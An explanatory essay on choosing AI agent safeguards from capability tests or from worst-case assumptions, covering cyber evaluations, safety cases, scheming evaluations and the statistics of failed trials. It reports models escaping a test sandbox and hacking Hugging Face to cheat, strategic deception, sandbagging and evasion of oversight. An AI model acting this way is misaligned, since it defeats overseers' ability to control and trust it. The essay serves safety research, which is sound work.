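# Should defences for AI agents rest on capability tests or on worst-case assumptions?

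## What is a developer choosing between?

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. A chatbot can explain what is wrong with a program, while an agent can also open the program's files, rewrite them, run the result and fix whatever broke. People can use these abilities to cause harm, and an agent can also cause harm that nobody asked for, so developers add safeguards to limit it. These include filters on requests, limits on access, isolation from the internet, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Safeguards cost money and get in the way of honest users. How strong they need to be depends on what the agent can do, which developers often know only roughly at release.

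### A coding agent in February 2026

OpenAI faced the problem when it was about to release GPT-5.3-Codex, an agent that writes and runs code. An agent that can find flaws in its user's software can also find them in other people's, so attackers would want to use it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for severe risks, defines a "High" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It must then have strong safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it.

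OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, reports the test results. OpenAI tested the new agent on puzzles from hacking competitions, attacks on real web applications, and 15 break-in scenarios in simulated networks. The agent solved 12 of the scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It scored 90% on the web applications, up from 87%, and the two models tied on the puzzles. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. But OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated networks were easier to attack than a well-defended real one. The agent also solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate test by Irregular, an outside security lab.

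A developer in this position can test first and match the safeguards to the result. OpenAI had done so seven weeks earlier with GPT-5.2-Codex. In its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the company judged the agent very capable at hacking but not consistent enough to be rated High, and it released the agent with lighter protections. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made the same approach a rule. It allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the relevant threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

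The alternative is to assume that a model has the ability and build defences for it. The news site TechInformed reported that scores on hacking puzzles had risen from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a few months, and that OpenAI was planning and testing as if each new model could reach the High level. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was at that level but could not rule it out, so it treated the agent as High. It therefore added a monitor that reads prompts, tool use and outputs, a system of strikes against suspicious accounts, and identity checks for people who often use the riskier functions.

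This was a mixed case, since OpenAI assumed the agent had the ability only after its scores were too high to rule it out. Under a stricter policy, OpenAI would have switched on the safeguards regardless of the scores. A developer also chooses separately for each kind of harm, as OpenAI did in the same release. For AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, OpenAI concluded from its tests that the agent was below High and added no safeguards. For biology, it treated the agent as High, as it already did with its other recent models.

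### Ability, tendency and the source of the harm

A capability evaluation tests what a model or agent can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. An agent with the access and skill to delete a company's database has that capability, even if it never does so unprompted. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines capability more tightly, as what a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". It also separates competence, which is having the ability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. Much of the difficulty with testing is that a score records performance, while developers need to know about competence to decide on safeguards.

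Before releasing an agent, developers also test whether it tends to behave well, but these tests are cruder than capability tests. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), most indicators of propensity are simple aggregates of some bias or habit, without a formal model like the one that relates ability to task difficulty. Tendencies also change with circumstances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the less a deployer knows about the conditions an agent will meet, the more evaluation has to rely on capability. A developer that releases an agent to the general public knows very little about those conditions.

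Harm can come from misuse, where a person directs the agent to do damage, or from misalignment, where the agent acts against what its developers and users intended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for instance when it obediently helps a criminal. A misaligned model may also be too weak to do much damage. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case that involved both ability and misalignment. Without any instruction from a malicious user, models undergoing an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

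Which safeguards help depends on whether the harm comes from a malicious user or from the model itself. An identity check may stop a criminal, but it does nothing about an agent that oversteps on its own. OpenAI therefore lists separate protections for each source of harm. Its protections against malicious users are refusals that are hard to trick, monitoring of use, and access limited to people it has reason to trust. Its protections against a misaligned model are oversight of the model's actions and system designs that deny the model the permissions it would need to cause harm. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had to cover both sources when it prepared its later model Astra for release, and that the danger from the model itself was already present during internal development.

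A threat model sets out who or what could cause a harm, how, and against what target. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.3-Codex covered sustained campaigns of espionage, coercion or disruption, and excluded phishing and simple malware as ordinary abuse. A test score is hard to interpret without a threat model. CSIS compares the harmful outcome to a gate at some height, an attacker's existing skill, money and equipment to a partly built ladder, and AI's help to extra rungs. The same extra rungs may get a state programme through the gate but leave a novice far below it.

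A developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. OpenAI's thresholds concern severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing risks and needs safeguards before release. A model at the next threshold, Critical, opens a route to harm with no ready precedent and needs safeguards during development. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, for its hacking ability. These definitions date from April 2025 and may change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds.

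### Four ways to argue that an agent is safe

With either approach, the developer ends up claiming that the agent is safe enough to release. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation set out such claims in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in the particular setting where people will use it. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

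*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond.

- Inability: the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed, as an infant who cannot yet walk could not steal the diamond.
- Control: the system could not cause the harm given the restrictions around it, as a robber in jail cannot reach the diamond.
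- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended, as a capable thief might be firmly committed to obeying the law.
- Deference: an AI adviser at least as credible as human judges vouches for the system, as the owner of the diamond might take the word of a security firm.

Only the inability argument depends wholly on the agent being weak. A control argument also depends on what the agent can do, but only relative to the safeguards, so a developer can tighten the restrictions if the agent is stronger. With a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts from the start that the agent could cause harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of an adviser, which must itself be competent and honest.

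The inability argument is attractive because if an agent cannot do the damage, its developer need not show that its filters work or that its staff would notice an attack. But the argument weakens as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control and later on trustworthiness, and events have roughly followed that order. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its confidence in the areas it tracked had until then rested on its models' own limitations. Ten months later Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.3-Codex for its ability to sabotage AI research and found scores near the maximum. According to OpenAI, Apollo commented that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on inability. The tasks were short and Apollo had explicitly instructed the model to carry out sabotage, so the result is evidence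 of the model's ability but only weak evidence of its tendency to sabotage.

A developer that tests an agent and finds a low score can argue that the agent is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm, which is called an inability argument. If the developer instead assumes the agent is highly capable, it can't make that argument and has to show that control or trustworthiness is enough to make the agent safe.

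### What "worst case" can mean

A developer who makes a worst-case assumption designs safeguards as if some dangerous condition were present, whether or not tests have shown it. The assumption can be about the agent's ability, the agent's intent, or the skill of the human attacker, and a developer can make any one of these assumptions without the others.

OpenAI assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex was a capable hacker, but not that its customers were hostile. Any logged-in user could use the advanced hacking functions by default, subject to monitoring, and only frequent users of the riskier ones had to prove who they were. This assumption also did not commit OpenAI to believing that the agent was plotting anything.

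In a control argument, a developer assumes the worst about an agent's intent but measures its capability. Clymer and colleagues describe the assumption as being that some models and some users will pursue the best strategy they have for causing a catastrophe. The developer's testers then look for such strategies and try to show that none would succeed against the safeguards. Testing can therefore show that an agent cannot get past a particular monitor, even if the developer assumes it is as hostile as possible.

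The test-first approach also makes the assumption about attackers. OpenAI designs its evaluations to approximate everything a skilled adversary could extract from a model. Testers use the most powerful settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best supporting software available. If the company plans to publish the weights, they should also train the model further, as an attacker could. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since attackers' methods keep improving. So a developer that tests its agent's ability instead of assuming it may already be assuming a lot about the people who will try to abuse the agent. The two approaches differ mostly over the agent's ability, though its intent also matters when the worry is that it might hide what it can do.

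### Too little protection and too much

A developer that underrates its agent's abilities releases a capable hacking tool with light safeguards, while one that overrates them burdens a harmless product with unnecessary safeguards. In computer security, those safeguards partly hinder the people who would stop attacks. Defenders probe networks and adapt known exploits to check that a repair works, and OpenAI notes that the same techniques can be used for unauthorised access and large-scale disruption. A filter meant to stop attackers will therefore sometimes block defenders too. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. CSIS argues on similar grounds against restricting such models too heavily, since defenders need them before attackers have them.

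Governments face the same pair of errors on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. A developer may also discover one error later than the other. A security engineer blocked by the filter will probably complain the same day, but a developer who has underrated an agent may not find out until somebody uses it for an attack.

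## How does an argument that an agent is too weak to do harm work?

Developers often rely on an inability argument without spelling it out. Low test scores justify a release only if several other things are true, for instance that the testers thought of the right attacks and that the test puzzles resemble those attacks. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out the whole argument for hacking. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and at the government body now called the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Their template describes an imaginary system, so it contains no real results. It deals with people misusing a system. Other researchers wrote the version for agents that act against their developers.

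### Claims, arguments and evidence

The template uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence, a notation from older safety-critical industries. It starts at the top with broad claims that nobody could prove directly, such as "this system does not make attackers more dangerous", and works down to claims narrow enough to check against a record, such as "the system scored below this level on that set of tasks".

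An argument links a claim to the claims that support it. The template relies mainly on two kinds. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, a developer might argue that a system adds no serious hacking risk because it adds none by any route on a list. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, a developer might use a system's low score on puzzles to argue that it has low ability against real software.

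Either step can go wrong, so each comes with a side-claim, a statement that must be true for the step to work. The side-claim for decomposition is that the list is complete, and for substitution it is that the puzzles are representative. The evidence, at the bottom of the diagram, can include test results, expert opinion and outside reviews. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false despite its evidence. Goemans and colleagues put defeaters in the diagram beside the claims they threaten, and they expect a full safety case to state what the developer will do about each one.

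### From the objective to a threat model

The argument's top-level objective is to show that releasing the system poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues state this objective in words because they think nobody can yet measure such risks reliably, and a numerical limit would suggest more precision than test scores have. They leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable in return for a system's benefits.

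The developer first divides the risk by field, such as hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. This step depends on the side-claim that no major field is missing and that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. In the template, hacking is then divided into conventional attacks, which use techniques that defenders already see and understand, and novel attacks, which use unknown methods.

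Experts can list the main conventional attacks as threat models. In the template's main example, the system could make a "technical non-expert" as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at attacking flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as power, water and health services. The non-expert might be a data analyst or engineer who knows little about security. The apprentice has one to three years of professional experience or is a low-end hacker for hire. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, so the system would be supplying the missing skill.

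The side-claim is that the developer has chosen the right threat models. Published research on threats or a review by outside specialists serves as evidence for it. The defeater is that governments do not disclose every method of attack, so the developer's list of threats may have gaps that only a national security agency could fill.

### From a threat model to a score

Testers cannot let an AI system attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues chose capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must retrieve a string of characters hidden in a target system. A computer can mark these puzzles by checking whether the solver found the string. Their template has one set of puzzles for discovering flaws and another for exploiting them. A discovery puzzle might involve identifying the faulty file and then the faulty code.

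Evaluators set the score threshold by finding out how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same puzzles with only an internet search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-experts solve 10 puzzles in 100 and apprentices solve 40. A score of 25 with the system's help would support the claim that the system cannot turn a non-expert into an apprentice, and a score of 45 would contradict it. Experiments are the best way to set these baselines, though volunteers do not have a criminal's motives or constraints. Expert estimates are the other source of evidence.

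This stage of the argument can fail in two ways. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the system happens to do badly. Scores on separate puzzles may also not reflect what the system can do by combining skills. The main proposed remedy is to have outsiders validate the choice of tasks.

The developer must also decide how to run the test. In a human uplift study, people try the tasks with the system's help through a chat window. In an automated test, an agent built on the system works alone. In a mixed version, a human evaluator gives the agent hints or adjusts its tools. An attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that is more capable than the same attacker using a chatbot, so one threat model may need several set-ups.

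The lowest claim in the diagram is that the system scored below the threshold in a given set-up. The evidence is the test result, which an independent review checks for errors. A side-claim is that the testers drew out as much ability as the attacker in the threat model could. That takes limited effort if the attacker is a data analyst with $1,000. If the attacker is a state, the testers need the best known prompts, tools and extra training, and even then the state may have private data on software flaws that would train the system better. The side-claim can fail if the testers draw out too little of the system's ability or, in theory, if the system deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), which the paper describes as very unlikely for the models of 2024.

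### Why the easiest scenario comes first

A low score on these puzzles applies to only one kind of attacker and one kind of target. To avoid testing every combination, Goemans and colleagues have developers begin with the threat model that requires the least sophisticated ability to cause unacceptable harm. They reason that if the system cannot raise a data analyst to the level of an apprentice, it is unlikely to be of serious concern anywhere else.

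The argument works only if the developer has correctly identified the easiest scenario. The scenarios must also be ordered by difficulty, so that any system able to help with a harder one could also help with the easiest. This is plausible when the harder attack needs everything the easier one needs and more, but less so when skilled and unskilled attackers need different kinds of help. A novice needs complete and correct instructions, while an expert can spot a mistake and may benefit from a partial answer.

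A result from chemistry and biology shows that a model can help stronger users before it helps weaker ones, which is the reverse of what the easiest-first rule requires. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says outside testers found that the model could save time for technically trained users but was of minimal and sometimes negative use to people with less training. A study of novices alone would have missed the benefit to trained users. Saving time is a smaller gain than acquiring a new level of skill, and the company judged the overall help too slight to cause severe harm. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own measure. It records whether an attacker moves up a level of skill, but not whether a system lets attackers of the same skill carry out more or larger attacks.

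### Attacks that nobody can list

This testing covers only conventional attacks. Testers cannot write puzzles for a method nobody has thought of, so the claim that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk depends on what the developer will do after release. The template requires evidence that the developer monitors how people use the system and how attacks are changing elsewhere. It also requires a written procedure for revising the safety case when something new appears, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline quickly.

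The first defeater is that a new kind of attack could do its damage before the developer notices or reacts. The second is that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the model's weights, the emergency procedure cannot work, because other people will still have copies. Goemans and colleagues noted in 2024 that no earlier release of a language model had led to a novel attack, and they regarded the danger as speculative.

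This part of the template relies on monitoring and emergency shutdown, which are safeguards, so it is not strictly an inability argument. A developer who uses the template is arguing that the system is too weak to carry out known attacks and that staff will respond in time to any others.

Several claims about completeness have no supporting evidence. One is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every possible attack, which is true by definition. Goemans and colleagues also assume that the proxy tasks could be inadequate only because the tasks or thresholds were poorly chosen, and that under-elicitation and sandbagging are the only key reasons for a misleadingly low score. These two assumptions could be false, and the diagram would still look complete if a problem were missing from it. They call this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this type.

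### Where confidence should fall

In the template, a claim is either true or false. With the invented thresholds above, a system that solves 39 puzzles passes, and so does one that solves five, though few people would feel equally safe with both. The authors suggest attaching a probability to each claim in later versions.

AISI's commentary on the template, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, calls it a good argument that a system with low enough ability is not unacceptably unsafe. Confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold, where it matters more whether the tests measure the real danger, whether a system could do harm while below the threshold, and whether it might be sandbagging. Developers of more capable systems will therefore need further arguments, for instance that their safeguards prevent misuse. Even for weak systems, a full case would also have to cover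 the organisation, including its safety culture and staff training.

Google DeepMind's hacking tests show how a developer can make this argument when a model is close to a critical level of ability. The company sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next round of testing. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the company's 12 hardest hacking challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it above the alert threshold. The company then relied on 13 new challenges that simulated complete, multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, so the company concluded that the model was below the critical level, but kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

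The new challenges were more realistic, and the company had commissioned them because it expected the old ones to become too easy. Still, a developer that switches to a harder test when its model passes the old one is exposed to the defeater about convenient choices of task, so outside validation matters more after the switch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) also place hacking ability above the alert threshold but below the critical level.

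Some researchers expected the argument to stop working soon, including the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris, who predicts in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". OpenAI has placed Astra at its Critical level for hacking, so it can no longer argue that its most capable models are too weak to do harm that way. Arguments that a model is too weak to act against its own developer have lasted longer.

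### When the agent itself is the danger

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, adapted the approach to agents that might act against their developers. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They break the probability of harm into three factors:

P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

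The vertical bar means "given that", so the middle factor is the probability that an agent will scheme, given that it is able to. The factors can be multiplied because an agent cannot do harm through scheming unless it schemes, and cannot scheme unless it is able to. With invented values of one half, one tenth and one hundredth, the probability of harm would be one in 2,000. The authors use the formula to organise the reasoning, and they warn that any real estimates would very likely be miscalibrated.

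If any one factor is close to zero, the product is too. A developer can therefore argue that the first factor is small because the agent is unable to scheme, without settling what it would do if it could. Or the developer can argue that the last factor is small because, even with no safeguards in place, a scheming agent would be too weak to do serious damage. Balesni and colleagues call these arguments "scheming inability" and "harm inability". A control argument also reduces the last factor, but relies on safeguards. The middle factor depends on the agent's goals, and they thought the science of measuring those was too immature to support a safety case.

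Testing for scheming ability requires a definition of it. Under their definition, an agent with a goal and a strong incentive to scheme must first realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it and can affect whether it succeeds. It must then see the advantage of playing along, evading or disempowering the overseer, or changing the overseer's goals, and be able to carry out at least one of these plans. An agent that cannot do this might still have bad goals, but its developers could catch its harmful behaviour more easily.

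To argue from test results that an agent is unable to do harm, evaluators map the abilities it would need and how they depend on one another. They design tasks for each ability, use the results to estimate how likely the agent is to succeed at each task, and combine the estimates. The map must include every relevant ability, the tasks must cover the map and resemble real conditions, and the testers must bring out nearly all of the agent's ability. The hacking template has much the same weak points, but the two papers share an author, so their agreement is not wholly independent.

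Two further difficulties are particular to agents. First, an agent's inability to scheme only helps if the harm requires scheming, and a person could train a model to carry out a plan it would never have devised. Second, the developer of a simple chatbot can argue that it has no means of moving money or running programs, but a highly autonomous agent might acquire tools that nobody meant to give it. Balesni and colleagues concluded that developers had not yet confidently satisfied many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

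### Google DeepMind's scheming case

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an argument of this kind for the company's Gemini models in May 2025. They argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or an organisation's decisions. One is basic situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. The other is stealth, the ability to get round oversight as well as the most capable humans can. Because a model needs both, the developer only has to show that one is missing.

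The researchers built 11 tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In one awareness test, a settings file limits how much text the agent can write at a time, and the task needs more, so the agent succeeds only if it notices the limit and edits its own settings. In the original case, the company's model passed three of the 11 awareness tests and two of the five stealth tests. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had passed three of the 11 awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests the company was then using.

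Google DeepMind's threshold is qualitative. A model reaches it if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without additional safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold, but it treated the area as exploratory and had no explicit rule for how much risk of this kind to accept.

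Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind therefore could not rely on the model's good behaviour, but it still concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness.

Later models have weakened the half of the argument that relies on poor situational awareness. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three awareness tests that no earlier model could solve consistently. Its results on the other awareness tests were uneven and its stealth had barely changed, so it stayed below the alert threshold. In August, Gemini 3.7 Flash did better still on awareness, but its stealth was about the same. Google DeepMind said the model could correctly recognise when it was being tested but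 could not get past the test's restrictions. Under the original argument, a dangerous model needs only basic situational awareness. As awareness improves, the argument comes to depend on poor stealth, and therefore on the results of a handful of tests.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) moved the threshold, without changing its definition, into a new category of "tracked" levels, for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. The company will periodically assess the risk from any model that reaches the threshold, including the risk from use by its own staff. Its policy uses the inability argument for models that reach no level in the framework. The company considers these models acceptable for release because they should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm.

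Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* carries over the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash because the company saw no meaningful new abilities in the later model. This saves a round of testing, but the argument then also depends on the claim that the company's checks would have revealed any important change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, lists AI control among the protections for that larger model. This suggests that the company is preparing for models it can no longer assume are too weak to do harm.

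### The case for arguing from weakness

AISI points out that writing an inability argument down makes it easier for critics to object to a particular step. In Google DeepMind's scheming case, one critic might doubt that a model needs the stealth of the most capable humans to do severe harm. Another might accept that but doubt that the tests measure stealth. Better threat modelling would address the first objection, and better tests would address the second. AISI found that discussing the template with other researchers brought out many such disagreements and began to resolve some of them.

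Outsiders can also check the lower claims. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 hacking challenges, but it found an unintended shortcut on two of them. Google DeepMind had experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted them as solved. Readers can see this decision and tell that it made the model look more dangerous.

The strongest argument for this approach is that it ties safeguards to evidence. A developer can state in advance which test results would make it add protections, and users of a weak agent avoid restrictions meant for a strong one. If a developer assumes high ability regardless of the scores, no result can justify loosening its safeguards. AISI expects that the safety argument for a more capable system with safeguards will usually still include some claim about what the system cannot do.

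A developer can also combine an argument from weakness with other arguments. In a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, Anthropic (2025) argued that the models were weak at deception on complex tasks and, separately, that they lacked consistent dangerous goals. On the first point, it said it did not have high confidence that its tests had brought out the models' deception abilities.

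## What does a failed test prove?

An inability argument often rests on a run of failures, such as Gemini 3 Pro's failure to complete any of Google DeepMind's 13 newest hacking challenges. An agent that lacks the ability will fail every time, but one that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts will also fail 13 in a row about half the time. An agent that fails one task may also succeed at a slightly different one.

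### A floor but not a ceiling

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI. An agent that breaks into a test network can break into similar networks, so its safeguards must at least cope with that. If the agent fails, better tools or further training might have changed the result, and testers have no principled way to tell when they have brought out everything it can do.

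A July 2026 test of a Chinese model shows how much can depend on one success. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given a way in. If its true success rate is 10%, it would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time. The testers would then have seen it get about halfway through the attack on average and never finish.

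People who compare agents can make the same mistake. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, the basic agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified agents then solved seven of those 83 tasks, in 10 of 664 runs. The paper does not credit the modifications for these successes. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail eight straight runs 43% of the time, so the basic agent might have had a few such successes with more runs.

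Some researchers think tests can establish an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces one. Testers stand in for attackers, so if the testers are at least as skilled and well resourced, the attackers should get no further than the testers did. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and has more skill. Barnett and Thiergart accept this logic for misuse in principle, but they think current evaluators don't meet this standard and might never match a hostile state.

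The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. A failed test can support an upper bound on what a particular kind of attacker could do with the model at the time of the test, but not on what anyone could ever do with it. Redwood Research concedes that no developer can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, and suggests repeating the tests as methods improve. Comparing the testers with the attacker is harder when the agent itself is the threat, because a misaligned agent might use abilities that no tester had found.

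### How many failures are enough?

Even if the tasks are right and the testers are skilled, they need enough attempts. Suppose that each attempt is independent of the others and has the same chance of success, p. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After ten straight failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. If it were any higher, ten straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. By the same 5% threshold, testers need 299 straight failures to put the rate below 1%.

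| Straight failures in testing | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

The last column matters because attackers can try again. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if every attempt in testing failed, an attacker who gets as many tries as the testers made could still have a 95% chance that at least one of those tries succeeds. This is a serious problem where retrying is easy, as when an agent searches a copy of a program for flaws on the attacker's own machine. It matters less in attacks on live networks, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

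Testing several abilities increases the number of trials needed again. If a developer tests ten abilities and accepts a 5% chance of error on each, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one of them absent can reach 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which leaves 0.5% for each ability. Testers then need 528 straight failures per ability to put its success rate below 1%, or 5,280 in total. They can skip the correction if the developer will release the agent only when all ten abilities appear to be absent, because an agent that has even one of them would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

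In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability into a formal test. The developer names a safety threshold, such as a 1% success rate, and uses the number of successes in a set of independent trials to show that the model's true rate is below it. The paper derives exact tests for small samples and calculates how often each would give the right answer. For evaluations of several abilities, it covers the Bonferroni correction and the less strict Simes correction.

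A test can allow some successes. A model with a true success rate of one in 1,000 is well below the 1% threshold, yet it has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials, which would spoil the result. Testers can instead plan 473 trials and allow one success. The risk of wrongly passing a model at the 1% threshold stays at 5%, and the one-in-1,000 model now passes 92% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which testers check the evidence after every trial. They compare how well a dangerous success rate and a safe one explain the results so far, and stop once one explains them sufficiently better than the other. When the model lacks the ability, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees. Ruling out a success rate of exactly 1% still takes at least 299 trials, because a model with that rate would fail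 every trial in a shorter run more than 5% of the time. The saving is relative to larger fixed tests, which use extra trials to allow for a lucky success.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had reported a dangerous ability as absent with too little statistical power to support the accompanying policy claims. The testers would have had a poor chance of telling a model just above the implied threshold from one safely below it, though this does not mean the models had those abilities.

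### When a clean result is strong evidence

A run of failures can still be informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should shift a reader's belief. Kaur works at the research arm of a security company and studies tests for harmful answers, but the same arithmetic applies to tests of ability. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. That result is about 14 times as likely if its true rate of harmful answers is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps to tell those two rates apart. A model with a 0.1% rate would produce this result 59% of the time.

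Tests of this size can therefore support claims about common failures but not about very rare ones. Kaur calculates how many clean results a regulator would need if it began with no view either way and thought releasing an unsafe model was 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need 915 clean results to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, and about 92,000 to distinguish a 0.01% rate from a 0.005% rate.

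Testers learn more from each attempt when their test better separates models that have an ability from models that don't. Suppose a team of experts brings out an ability in 90% of campaigns against models that have it, and seems to find it in 10% of campaigns against models that don't. The team is then nine times as likely to find nothing when the model lacks the ability as when it has it. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence when the harm rate in question is 0.1%. To learn how well their method works, testers have to try it on a model known to have the ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the method succeeds on them.

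Other researchers need fewer trials because they choose each one using earlier results or extrapolate from the trials they have run. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), an auditor picks each new case based on earlier results and sometimes reaches a rigorous conclusion after only 20 observations. A pass shows that the system is robust only if the auditor's search is powerful enough to find any failure that exists. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can forecast how a model will behave when it receives up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested.

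### Trials that are not independent

All these counts are wrong if the trials resemble one another. Testers often write a few dozen templates and reword each one many times. If a model fails on one version, it will probably fail on the others, so 25 versions provide much less evidence than 25 separate prompts. Kaur gives a standard correction in which the effective number of trials is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number, m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts in a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is 29% of the actual number, so a test that needed 299 independent trials would need about 1,000. Similarly, an expert who sends a model 100 messages, each adapted to its last reply, has run only one trial.

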